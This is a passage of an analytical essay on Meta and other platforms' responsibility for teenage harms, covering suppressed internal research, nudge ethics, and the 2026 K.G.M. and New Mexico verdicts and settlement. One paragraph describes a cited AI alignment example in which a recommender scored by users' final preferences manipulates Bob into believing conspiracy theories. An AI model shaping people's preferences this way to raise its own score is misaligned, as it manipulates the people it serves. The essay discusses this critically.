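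Cayce Savage, who led research on young people's safety in virtual reality, said Meta had told her not to study what kinds of harm children were experiencing, according to WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms*. A letter from the Office of Senator Blackburn cites guidance barring researchers from asking teenagers questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image. Researchers can have good ethical reasons to avoid those subjects with teenagers, but Meta's legal staff reportedly cited "regulatory concerns". Meta's spokesperson responded publicly to the allegation that the company had erased data. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) called Meta's responses "dishonest, at best". No court has tested these accounts, though they are consistent with documents that reached a court in Washington.

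Those documents were four sets of messages between Meta researchers from November 2022 to July 2023. Meta had handed them over in a lawsuit by the District of Columbia, then demanded them back under attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential legal advice out of evidence. Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court rejected the demand in October 2025, in the *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. In two sets, the researchers described advice from Meta's lawyers to remove parts of research that showed the company knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. In a third, they described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of lawsuits.

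Privilege doesn't protect advice that a client seeks in order to commit a crime, a fraud or, in the District, similar misconduct. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had used its lawyers to obscure its liability, but stressed that she had not decided whether it had done so. Meta said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

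In January 2026, two California courts considered the same documents and reached the opposite conclusion. The federal court had sworn statements from the employees, which Williams had declined to consider, and found that the versions from before and after the advice still existed. The state court held that lawyers may advise on the direction of future research and on whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. In July, the District's Court of Appeals left Williams's ruling in place only because the record did not "clearly and indisputably" rule out her conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026).

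The California view of privilege seems safer, since companies need to be able to ask lawyers about risk. But it does little to address the worry about research, because if a lawyer blocks a study before it starts, there is nothing to destroy.

Press leaks, as well as lawsuits, discouraged research. Zuckerberg's email and the restrictions Sattizahn described followed a leak to the press, about a year before the federal court cases against social media companies were combined. Protecting research from use in court would therefore remove only part of the incentive to avoid it. Research still continued, as the 2023 presentation shows.

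### Making ignorance less attractive

One response is to require companies to investigate. Constructive knowledge already does this weakly, because a company can be liable for what it should have found out. Companies therefore have the strongest incentive to stay ignorant under laws that require actual knowledge, such as the children's privacy law. Mandatory risk assessment goes further than constructive knowledge by requiring companies to look for harm in advance. But a company can meet that requirement with a study that omits the important questions, which is roughly what Sattizahn says happened when Meta dropped questions about psychological harm.

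Outside researchers are less likely to avoid awkward questions, if they can get the data. Meta confirmed in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that it could not block the findings of the 2020 election studies. But Michael Wagner, who observed the project and found the work trustworthy, told Tech Policy Press that it was "independence by permission". Meta had also blocked other social scientists from collecting data themselves and disabled some of their accounts, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Researchers' access needs legal protection so that companies cannot withdraw it after unwelcome results. The auditor and research foundation in Meta's settlement may provide some of this independence.

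Courts could also penalise companies for concealing research rather than for doing it. In 2021, Mosseri told Congress, "I don't believe the research suggests that our products are addictive." If the states' claim depends on whether that statement was misleading, Meta could have avoided the claim by describing the research accurately. Under this approach, companies could study their products without fear of being penalised for it, provided they didn't contradict the results in public. On its own, though, it would also reward a company that did no research and said nothing. It works better alongside a duty to investigate, so that companies can be penalised for both silence and ignorance.

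### The tobacco comparison

Morris reports that one Meta employee compared burying Project Mercury's result to tobacco companies "doing research and knowing cigs were bad and then keeping that info to themselves". The comparison is strongest on concealment, if the allegations are true, but the findings were very different. Smoking kills many smokers, while the best experiments on leaving Facebook found a small average improvement in mood.

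Critics of the verdicts also point out that speech affects people differently. One critic, Cohn, told Bloomberg Government that a cigarette "will invariably and inherently kill you". That is an exaggeration, because many smokers die of something else, and a tobacco company can't predict which smokers its cigarettes will kill. But smoking harms practically everyone's lungs, whereas some teenagers said Instagram made them less lonely.

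Another difference is that nicotine dependence is a recognised diagnosis, while the main American psychiatric manual doesn't list social media addiction. The federal judge did not treat this as decisive, because the manual dates from 2013 and the association that publishes it has since defined the term. She also thought a jury could understand "addictive" to mean that the products were designed to cause compulsive use.

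The lawsuits are more alike. A legal scholar told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that, as with tobacco, different kinds of plaintiffs were suing on different legal theories at the same time, which makes one large settlement more attractive. Thousands of individuals, more than a thousand school districts and about 30 states have sued social media companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial*. This similarity helps predict how the cases will end, but it isn't evidence that the products are equally harmful.

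Platforms have less excuse than tobacco companies for two reasons. It is hard to remove nicotine from cigarettes without losing customers, but Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction in its ranking to zero without losing engagement. Platforms also keep a detailed record of each user and decide what to show that person next, whereas a cigarette company knows little about any particular smoker.

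## The moral argument from foreseen influence to responsibility, and the reply that users choose

A company can be morally responsible for what its ranking does to people whether or not a court would make it pay. The moral case against a platform has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The platform's ranking caused a change in its users.
2. The company knew this or could easily have found out.
3. It could have reduced the change at a reasonable cost.
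4. Users had no fair chance to notice the change or refuse it.
5. Therefore, the company bears responsibility for the change.

The four premises leave out whether the change was bad. A feed that gave someone a love of chess might satisfy all four, and nobody would object. The argument must therefore also assume that the change harmed users or that they had good reason to reject it. The reply that users choose freely is mostly an objection to this assumption.

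### Objections to the premises

A company can dispute causation by pointing out that other people write the posts, users decide what to click, and a feed has to have some order. Even a chronological feed influences people, because it favours whoever posts most. But the company chooses between several possible orders and can measure how their effects differ, so it is fair to hold it responsible for the difference. Critics then have to show that difference for each effect, and the 2020 election experiments found no significant difference in hostility between the parties.

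An honest company could also misread its data, because a long session looks the same whether the user is enjoying it or can't stop. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) suggests some ways to tell the difference. A platform could ask people how long they had wanted to stay and compare the answers with how long they stayed, or it could put a suggested break in the feed. People who still want to watch will mostly carry on, while people who were only hooked will often leave. Meta already surveys users in the middle of a video feed and could easily do either, so it has less excuse than a start-up would for not checking.

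Companies may object that less engagement means less revenue, and that features which hook some users please others. Some fixes cost almost nothing, like Facebook's change to the angry reaction. If a fix does reduce engagement, but people give up only time they had wanted to spend elsewhere, the company alone bears the cost. Bhargava and Velasquez, in *Ethics of the Attention Economy*, argue that people could get whatever benefits social media has without addiction. This is plausible for messages from friends, but less clear for a feed of short videos, where the same clip may be both more enjoyable and harder to stop watching.

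Finally, users can't see the feed they would otherwise have had, and a gradual change in themselves is hard to notice. This makes the influence harder to refuse, even though users know that feeds are personalised, many can change their settings, and anyone can leave. Bhargava and Velasquez add that endless scrolling removes the bottom of the page, where people used to decide whether to continue. Refusing later may not help, since turning ranking off in the X experiment made no detectable difference to the views of people who already used it. A fair chance to refuse would have to come early, with a plain account of what the ranking tends to do and an alternative that the user can keep.

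### Blame, compensation and future conduct

"Responsibility" can mean that a company deserves blame, that it owes someone compensation, or that it must act differently from now on. Blame depends heavily on what the company knew. A company that honestly mistook its users' compulsion for enjoyment deserves less blame than one that read a clear warning and ignored it.

Compensation depends more on causation, because the company must have harmed the particular person it pays. Suppose a feature makes 2 users in 100 seriously unhappy, and another 4 would have been just as unhappy without it. If nothing distinguishes the six, each has a one in three chance of having been harmed by the feature. None of them can show that it probably caused their unhappiness, even though the company has certainly harmed two of them.

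The company still has a strong reason to change the feature. A credible warning of harm and a cheap fix may be enough to create a duty to act, even before anyone has proved the harm. This duty also depends less on whether users had a fair chance to refuse. A user who ignored a clear warning has a weaker claim to compensation, but the company may still have to fix a design that it knows will affect people who ignore warnings.

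### What users' choices show

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. If people freely return to an app every day, they presumably expect to benefit from it, and critics who think they know better need good evidence. The value users put on social media apps also supports the claim. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up an app for four weeks. Users wanted an average of $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, and about 90 per cent put a positive value on access.

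Even if a user's choice to use an app is good evidence that it benefits her, the choice isn't necessarily consent to being changed. When she opens the app, she agrees to look at a feed, but not to become more conservative or more easily bored unless she knew this might happen.

The evidence of benefit has problems of its own. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and refills it, when some of his guests were hoping he would take it away. They model a user with an impulsive side and a thoughtful side, and count only the thoughtful side's preferences as what she really wants. After each video, the thoughtful side wants more with probability q. While she is still interested, a video is worth v to her on average, and watching it costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Once she has had enough, further videos are worth nothing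 to her. But each video has a probability p, which they call "moreishness", of hooking her impulsive side so that she watches the next one anyway. On average:

**Net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)**

**Videos watched = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)**

In each formula, the first term covers the videos she wants and the second covers those she watches only because she is hooked. The table uses invented numbers, with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

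| Feed | Videos she wants | Videos she watches | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish (p = 0) | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Moreish (p = 0.75) | 10 | 13 | 2 |
| Very moreish (p = 5/6) | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Extremely moreish (p = 0.9) | 10 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |
| Not moreish, but holds her interest longer | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |

Two of these feeds get her to watch 15 videos, but one gives her a benefit of 7.5 and the other gives her nothing. From session length alone, the company can't tell them apart. Suppose it can change only how moreish the feed is. As long as she gets any benefit she will keep coming back, and a more moreish feed will keep her longer. A company that maximises session length will therefore make the feed more moreish until her benefit is zero, the point beyond which she quits. The company in the model sincerely wants to make its users happy, and fails because it treats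 time spent as a measure of happiness.

The model favours the choice defence by assuming that a user correctly predicts how long she will get stuck, so she never visits a platform that makes her worse off on average. If real users predicted this as well, their return would show that the platform did them no net harm. But *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) found evidence that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems and pay too little attention to how habits form.

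### How much use people would rather avoid

Estimates of social media addiction vary widely between surveys. Bhargava and Velasquez cite one that classed 8.6 per cent of young Peruvians as addicted and another in which 59 per cent of American users felt that they were. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who summarise their results in *Digital addiction* (2026), measured behaviour instead. In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

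The researchers offered a random group of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and their use fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the comparison group, which suggests that part of their earlier use had been habit. The researchers also gave a random group a tool for setting daily limits, which blocked an app once its time was up. The tool was optional, but 89 per cent used it, and average app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which is hard to explain if they were already using the apps exactly as much as they wanted.

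The researchers used these results and an economic model to estimate that people would use the apps 31 per cent less, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. The estimated reduction was under 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and over 100 minutes a day for 13 per cent.

The participants were not representative of American adults, though adjusting for this raised the estimate. The experiment also included no children and took place before short videos had spread to most platforms. More importantly for the moral argument, the 31 per cent is the share of use due to self-control problems, not the share due to ranking. Someone might overuse a web browser or stay up messaging friends without a ranked feed. A company could measure how much ranking contributes by offering the same limit tool to people with ranked and chronological feeds and comparing how much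 it reduces use in each group.

People can overuse the apps and still be better off with them. The researchers estimate that self-control problems cost Americans about $20 billion a year, while estimates of a single platform's value to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. The choice defence may therefore hold for the first hour of daily use but not for the last 48 minutes. Companies that tune a feed for engagement are mostly competing for extra minutes, which may well be the ones users would rather have back.

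The limit tool reduced use by 16 per cent, compared with about 1.4 per cent for TikTok's prompt. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers studied adults and guided them through setting their limits, but it still makes it harder to argue that a company couldn't have done better.

### Staying because everyone else does

Bursztyn and colleagues also asked the students about an arrangement in which all participants at their university, including them, would give up the app for four weeks. The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave alone but would have paid $24 for this arrangement. The average Instagram user would have paid $6. Among users who wanted the app gone but still used it, 76 per cent on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. People who didn't use the apps wanted them gone even more, and 83 per cent of those who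 didn't use TikTok would have paid something.

How many users are caught in this trap depends on the question asked. Judging by their willingness to pay, 60 per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on its presence on campus, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46 and 57 per cent. As a check, the researchers asked about a maps app, and only 5 per cent wanted to live without it. Students may care more than older people about what their friends are doing.

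Each student's decision to stay can therefore be free and sensible without showing that the app makes students better off. An unhappy user may be even worse off if she leaves alone, so telling her to leave doesn't solve the problem. But this is weaker evidence against ranking than against the choice defence, because students would have a reason to stay where their friends are even if the feed were chronological. A company is more clearly responsible for features that add to the pressure to stay, such as Snapchat's "streaks", which count the consecutive days two people have sent each other photos.

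### When the ranking has shaped the choice

So far, the user's preferences have stayed the same. If the ranking changes them, engagement becomes weaker evidence of what is good for the user. Suppose people finish 90 per cent of the videos that are good for them by their own standards, and 30 per cent of the others. If half of all videos are good for them, a finished video has a 75 per cent chance of being good for them. Now suppose that months of recommendations have led people to finish 90 per cent of both kinds. A finished video then has only a 50 per cent chance of being good for them, the same as a video chosen at random.

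The economist Galbraith, in *The Dependence Effect*, made a similar point about consumer goods. He imagined demons filling a man each morning with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots. Supplying the goods would make sense, unless the man had cultivated the demons himself. According to Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith*, he concluded that nobody can defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates those wants.

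In his reply, *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961), Friedrich Hayek granted that most wants don't originate with the individual, but denied that this makes them unimportant. Few people would want to hear a string quartet if nobody had ever written one. Hayek is right that a want can be worth satisfying wherever it came from. But a company that has created a want still needs some evidence of its value besides people now acting on it.

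How much this matters depends on how much the ranking has changed people. If the completion rate for the other videos had risen only from 30 to 40 per cent, a finished video would still have a 69 per cent chance of being a good one. The experiments on political attitudes mostly found little or no change, so engagement probably still has some value as evidence. A company that claims great power over what people want, as some do to advertisers, has less right to cite users' clicks in its defence.

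### Whether later approval is enough

A company might admit that its feed changed people and reply that those people are glad it did. This reply resembles a standard that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. A nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, thinks this standard is easy to apply when a nudge helps people reach a goal they already had. A smoker who wants to quit, and does so because of graphic warnings on the packet, approves of the warnings both before and after quitting.

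It is harder to test whether a nudge makes people better off by their own judgement when the nudge creates the preference. Sunstein imagines Mary, who is equally content with a cheap or an expensive health plan, whichever is the default. He admits that it isn't entirely comforting to approve a nudge because it succeeded in changing what people want, and recalls the last lines of Orwell's *1984*, in which a defeated man loves Big Brother. He still finds the test useful because it rules out anything people dislike afterwards. Robert Sugden objected, in a reply quoted in Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, that on this reading any nudge that changes someone's decision makes him better off by his own judgement. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the test gives no single answer for life-changing experiences, because people might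 be happy either way.

A ranking system makes the problem worse because it can try again every day and measure the result. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want a recommender to show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he will come to believe them and want to see them all the time. A system scored by Bob's final preferences gets its highest score by converting him.

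Asking Bob beforehand as well would protect him, but Pettigrew (2023) shows in *Nudging for changing selves* that asking both before and after can fail too. Suppose someone values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If she adopts a child, she will come to value parenthood at 12 and life without children at 8. She prefers parenthood both before and after, yet adopting leaves her much worse off, at 12 instead of 120. Similarly, someone could choose a feed willingly and still prefer it to everything else, but enjoy everything less because of it.

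Pettigrew's solution is to average the values of a person's present and future selves. If the present self counts for three-quarters, adopting scores 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99, against 120 for not adopting, so nobody should nudge her into it. But the method can be too lenient. In another of his examples, someone slightly prefers to remain childless, by 12 to 8, but as a parent would value parenthood at 128. Adopting scores 38, and Pettigrew accepts that the government could legitimately nudge this person to adopt. By the same arithmetic, a company could justify almost any change its feed caused, if the feed made people enthusiastic enough about the result. Pettigrew allows people to ignore future selves whose values they find abhorrent. That exception might protect Bob, but not someone whose feed had given her a passion for something trivial.

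*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* also describes a stricter rule, under which a system must do at least as well as no system at all, judged by every set of preferences the person might come to have. In Bob's case, the only system that passes is one that does nothing. The rule would probably also forbid showing horror films to the viewer who came to love them. A company also can't simply ask what people want deep down. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, points out that, according to behavioural economics, people have no stable ranking of their options.

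Because a feed can influence what its users approve of, their later approval is weak evidence in a company's favour. Their disapproval is strong evidence against it, because they disapprove despite that influence. Approval would count for more if people still gave it after a month away from the feed and an explanation of how it had influenced them. The moral argument is strongest when applied to compulsive use, which users themselves want to reduce, and weakest when applied to new tastes that they welcome. A shift in political views is harder to judge, since people who have changed their minds nearly always think they were right to.

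### Effects a company intends and effects it foresees

Companies want engagement and seldom want to make their users angry or sleepless, though they may foresee that they will. Many philosophers think the difference between intending a harm and foreseeing it matters morally. According to the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause a serious harm as a side effect of pursuing something good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. The usual example compares a pilot who bombs a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die, with one who bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale.

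Calling a harm a side effect doesn't excuse it under the doctrine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains. The good has to be large enough to justify the harm, and whoever causes the harm should look for less harmful ways to get the same result. An executive who approves a time limit for teenagers only on condition that it barely affects the company's metrics, as one at TikTok allegedly did, is making little effort to minimise overuse.

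It can also be difficult to say which harms are side effects. One test is whether the company's plan would still work if the harm disappeared. For anger on Facebook, it apparently would, at least in part, since engagement held up when the company stopped rewarding angry reactions. Compulsive use is different because the company profits from the extra viewing, which it would lose if everyone could stop when they wanted to. This is true even if the company doesn't want anyone to feel trapped.

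The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed a version of the doctrine that fits this case better. He thought a harm needs more justification when it results from deliberately involving the people harmed in a plan that depends on their involvement, even if the harm doesn't serve the plan. On this view, compulsive use is closer to an intended harm than to a side effect. But almost any harm a feed does to its users would fall into the same category, because the business depends on their involvement. Harms to people who don't use the platform, such as the students who felt left out, would need less justification.

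Experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe have shown that people are also more inclined to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Critics should therefore be careful about inferring a plan to addict teenagers from the fact that some teenagers can't stop using social media.

A ranking system that learns for itself can change users without anyone at the company intending or even expecting it. But once employees notice the effect and leave the system running, the company foresees that effect and can have a duty to stop it, even if the company never wanted it.

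## How American courts and states turned knowledge into liability

A company that foresees harm and lets it continue may deserve blame, but an American court can make it pay only if someone proves every element of a recognised legal claim. Users have mostly sued social media companies for negligence, while states have relied on deception and public nuisance. What a company knew matters in different ways for each of these claims, and a deception claim can succeed without proof that the product hurt anyone.

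### Where knowledge enters each claim

In California, a plaintiff who alleges negligent design must show that the company failed to take reasonable care over the design and that this failure was a substantial factor in harming her. Jurors weigh how likely and how serious the harm was, as far as the company knew or should have known, against the burden of a safer design. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand put a similar test into a formula, under which a defendant is negligent if:

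**B < P × L**

B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a company's research suggests that a feature will make 2 in 1,000 teenage users seriously depressed, and that each case does $50,000 of harm (these numbers are invented). P × L is $100 per user, so the company should make a fix that costs it $5 per user in lost advertising. If it had good reason to put the risk at 2 in a million, P × L would be ten cents, and it could reasonably leave the feature alone. Internal research can decide a negligence case because it affects how much risk the jury thinks the company should have foreseen.

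To win a failure-to-warn claim, a plaintiff must show that the company knew, or had reason to know, that its product was likely to be dangerous in ordinary use and that users wouldn't realise it. She must also show that a reasonable company would have warned them, and that the lack of a warning was a substantial factor in her harm. The last point can be hard to prove for a child, because a warning helps only if someone acts on it. TikTok's prompt after an hour of use, for example, hardly reduced viewing.

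Deception claims concern what a company says about its product. New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act covers false or misleading statements that a company makes "knowingly". The state's Supreme Court held in 1991 that "knowingly" includes making statements that a reasonably diligent company would have recognised as misleading. To collect a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, the state must show that the company acted wilfully. It doesn't have to prove that the product caused harm. A survey too weak to show that an app makes teenagers unhappy can therefore still help show that executives misled the public when they called the app safe.

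A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to everyone, such as the right to clean air. New Mexico's nuisance statute applies only to people who create or maintain a nuisance "knowingly" and without lawful authority, but the state's older common law, which judges developed case by case, has no such requirement.

Punitive damages are an extra award meant to punish malice, oppression or fraud. California courts can award them against a corporation only if an officer, director or managing agent committed or approved such conduct. A junior researcher's warning therefore does little to support punitive damages unless it reached someone senior.

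| Claim | What the company must have known | Must the claimant prove harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent design (California) | The risk, or enough that it should have known | Yes, to the plaintiff |
| Failure to warn (California) | The danger and users' ignorance of it, or enough that it should have known | Yes, to the plaintiff |
| Deception (New Mexico) | That its statements were misleading, or enough that it should have known; penalties require wilfulness | No |
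| Public nuisance by statute (New Mexico) | That it was creating or maintaining the nuisance | Yes, to the public, or a high probability of it |
| Public nuisance at common law (New Mexico) | Nothing in particular | Yes, to the public, or a high probability of it |
| Punitive damages (California) | Usually the danger, which someone senior consciously disregarded | Yes, to the plaintiff |

### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

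K.G.M., whose first name is Kaley, said that she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube at a young age and that this damaged her mental health. The Social Media Victims Law Center, whose lawyers represent her, says in *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026) that hers was the first American social media addiction case to reach a jury. It was a bellwether trial, a test case chosen to show how a large group of similar lawsuits might go. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial began.

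Her lawyers built much of the case on the companies' own documents. They told jurors about Google documents that compared some of the company's products to a casino, and about a message in which a Meta employee joked that "we're basically pushers". Such remarks could help persuade jurors that people inside the companies had seen a danger and carried on.

The main defence was causation. Meta argued that Kaley's troubles came from a difficult home life and other problems, and YouTube added that it was a video service, not a social network. California law makes a causation defence harder, because jurors needed only to find that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her problems, meaning that it made a more than trivial contribution. It didn't have to be the only cause or even the main one. A girl with an unhappy home may also be among the users who find it hardest to stop scrolling,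 so proof of trouble at home doesn't show that the apps did no damage.

In March 2026, the jury found by 10 votes to 2 (California requires nine in a civil case) that Meta and YouTube had designed their products negligently and failed to warn of the danger. It awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta ($2.1 million) and 30 per cent to YouTube ($900,000). It then added $3 million in punitive damages.

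These are small sums for the defendants. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, so it took in $2.1 million about every five and a half minutes. But thousands of people have brought similar claims, and 3,000 verdicts of this size would cost $18 billion.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict on 9 June. She found ample evidence for both the verdict and the punitive damages, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026). She also rejected the companies' arguments from free speech and from Section 230, the law that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of other people's content. Because the companies had asked her to replace the verdict, she had to read the evidence in the plaintiff's favour and ask whether a jury could have reached that result. They had also asked for a new trial, and a California judge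 may weigh the evidence herself when a defendant makes that request on the ground that the evidence was too weak. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) confirms that she refused this request too, which suggests she did not think the jury had clearly got it wrong.

Meta appealed in July. The jury decided only that negligent design and missing warnings had harmed one person. The verdict is compatible with the small average effect on mood in the deactivation experiments, and it doesn't show how many other users the apps have injured.

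### New Mexico's jury verdict

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 for deception and public nuisance. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the state deliberately challenged Meta's design choices and statements and left users' posts out of the complaint. A jury heard the deception claims from 2 February to 24 March 2026 and found that Meta had knowingly violated the Unfair Practices Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta ordered to pay $375 million for harming children* (2026).

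To count the violations, jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in the state used the platform but would have stayed away if Meta had properly informed them of its risks. They settled on 75,000. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty came to $375 million.

No record could show what those teenagers would have done with better information. Instagram had an average of about 180,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico between 2018 and 2024, according to Meta's data. The jury's number is about 42 per cent of that average, and a smaller share of all the teenagers who used Instagram in those years. But many American students stay on apps for their friends even though they would like the apps to disappear, so a clear warning might have driven away fewer teenagers than the jury assumed.

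An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), said that the jurors had determined that Meta "knowingly harmed children's mental health". This overstates the verdict. The jurors found that Meta had misled young people about the risks, not that those risks had come true. The judge had kept most of the nuisance evidence from the jury, and his instructions focused on what Meta had told young people about its platforms.

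### New Mexico's public nuisance ruling

Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the question of harm without a jury, after hearing three more weeks of evidence in May. On 6 August he ruled against Meta under both the statute and the common law, in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may make a factory stop its emissions but may not shut it down. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against the company. He treated the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its products, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. He considered the harm public because it spread to schools, hospitals and the police.

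His finding that Meta acted knowingly rested largely on internal documents. In a May 2020 presentation called "Teen Fundamentals", Meta's researchers described approval and acceptance as "huge rewards for teens". They added that the part of the brain responsible for judgment and foresight was still immature in teenagers, which left them very vulnerable. One graphic linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent. Another presentation, from August 2022, reported that 18.3 per cent of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4 per cent used the app when most people would be asleep. An internal report from 2018 had described autoplay and endless scrolling as "addictive-like".

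These documents clearly show that Meta designed for engagement and had identified risks to teenagers. It is less clear whether Meta knew that the features were causing the harm in New Mexico. Behaviour "associated with" problematic use could include the habits of teenagers who were happy with their use or were awake anyway. If an appeals court found the evidence that Meta knew too weak, it could still uphold the ruling under the common law, which doesn't require proof of knowledge.

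The evidence on causation is more open to challenge. Zachary Ward, a health scientist who testified for the state, estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. Among children with at least one concern, he put the share at 21 per cent. Together, these figures imply that nearly half of all the children had a concern, so Ward's category was broad. He had analysed a 2023 survey of the state's teenagers, adjusted for other influences it recorded, and reviewed the medical literature. But a survey doesn't record every influence on teenagers' mental health, and Allcott and colleagues had found non-experimental methods of this kind unreliable.

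Three scientific experts testified for Meta that studies do not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. Biedscheid thought their approach too restrictive and noted that none of them regularly treated patients. Treating patients does little to help an expert separate an app's effects from everything else in a teenager's life. But the experts applied a stricter standard than the law requires. The state had to show only that Meta's conduct probably contributed significantly to the harm, and the judge could weigh testimony from clinicians and teachers alongside the studies.

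He added that he would have reached the same conclusion without Ward's percentages, because features that count popularity and encourage use at all hours would very probably increase anxiety, depression and loss of sleep. This is plausible for late-night notifications but more doubtful for popularity counts, since Instagram's test of hiding "likes" had not changed overall measures of wellbeing.

Meta also blamed other companies and other hardships in young people's lives. Biedscheid agreed that both played a part, but held that neither excused Meta. A company that contributes substantially to a nuisance is liable even if others contribute too, and even if the people it harms were already vulnerable. He reduced the amount Meta owed to reflect its share of the market.

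The judge ordered $567 million for a fund to undo the damage over five years, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening. The state had proposed a fifteen-year plan, but he thought it would pay for harms that didn't yet exist. The IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* compares the fund to paying for an environmental clean-up, whereas the jury's $375 million punishes past conduct. The two sums total $942 million.

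Biedscheid also ordered changes for users under 18 in New Mexico, including a limit of 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram and restrictions on how Meta's AI chatbots may talk to them. Meta must keep providing data to outside researchers, and university review boards will decide who qualifies. This would remove some of Meta's control over research, which made the 2020 election studies look like "independence by permission".

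The judge did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendation algorithms, although he found that all three contribute to compulsive use. He feared that restricting them might violate Section 230 and the constitutional protection of speech, because they determine how people see other people's posts. He also thought it unfair to cripple Meta while its competitors kept the same features. Meta was therefore liable for a nuisance that he thought he could only partly stop. He relied instead on compulsory information about the risks, which seems a weak remedy for features he called "irresistibly compelling" for many users.

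Meta said it would appeal. Its five years of obligations are on hold during the appeal as long as it posts a bond.

### The settlement with the states

Twelve days after that ruling, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in federal court in Oakland. They were the first of 29 states that sued together in 2023 over compulsive use, misleading statements and the collection of children's data. Zuckerberg was due to testify. Meta said in a filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts called that unlikely if not impossible (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, Associated Press, 2026). On 26 August, just over a week into the trial, Meta settled for up to $17.1 billion.

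Reports differ on how many attorneys general signed the settlement with Meta. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) counts 52, while the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives 51. The published list has 51 names, from 47 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and Puerto Rico. Florida, New Mexico and Texas are missing. The American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) reports that Texas made a separate agreement with Meta. That agreement may explain the extra signatory in some counts, and it also seems to explain why Meta put the total at about $18 billion rather than $17 billion.

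The settlement as a whole can't have had court approval on 26 August, the day it was announced, though some accounts say a court approved it then. California's office described it that day as a proposal that needed a court's approval. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026) said that the state and Meta would ask for approval "in the coming days".

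About $12 billion of the money is guaranteed. The other $5 billion or so depends on rivals, including YouTube and TikTok, accepting similar restrictions and payments. Meta will pay over ten years, so the guaranteed part costs it about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6 per cent of its 2025 revenue. Some of the money settles claims unrelated to teenagers. The share for Massachusetts, for example, also covers claims over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that misused Facebook users' data.

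In some respects the settlement goes further than the New Mexico order.

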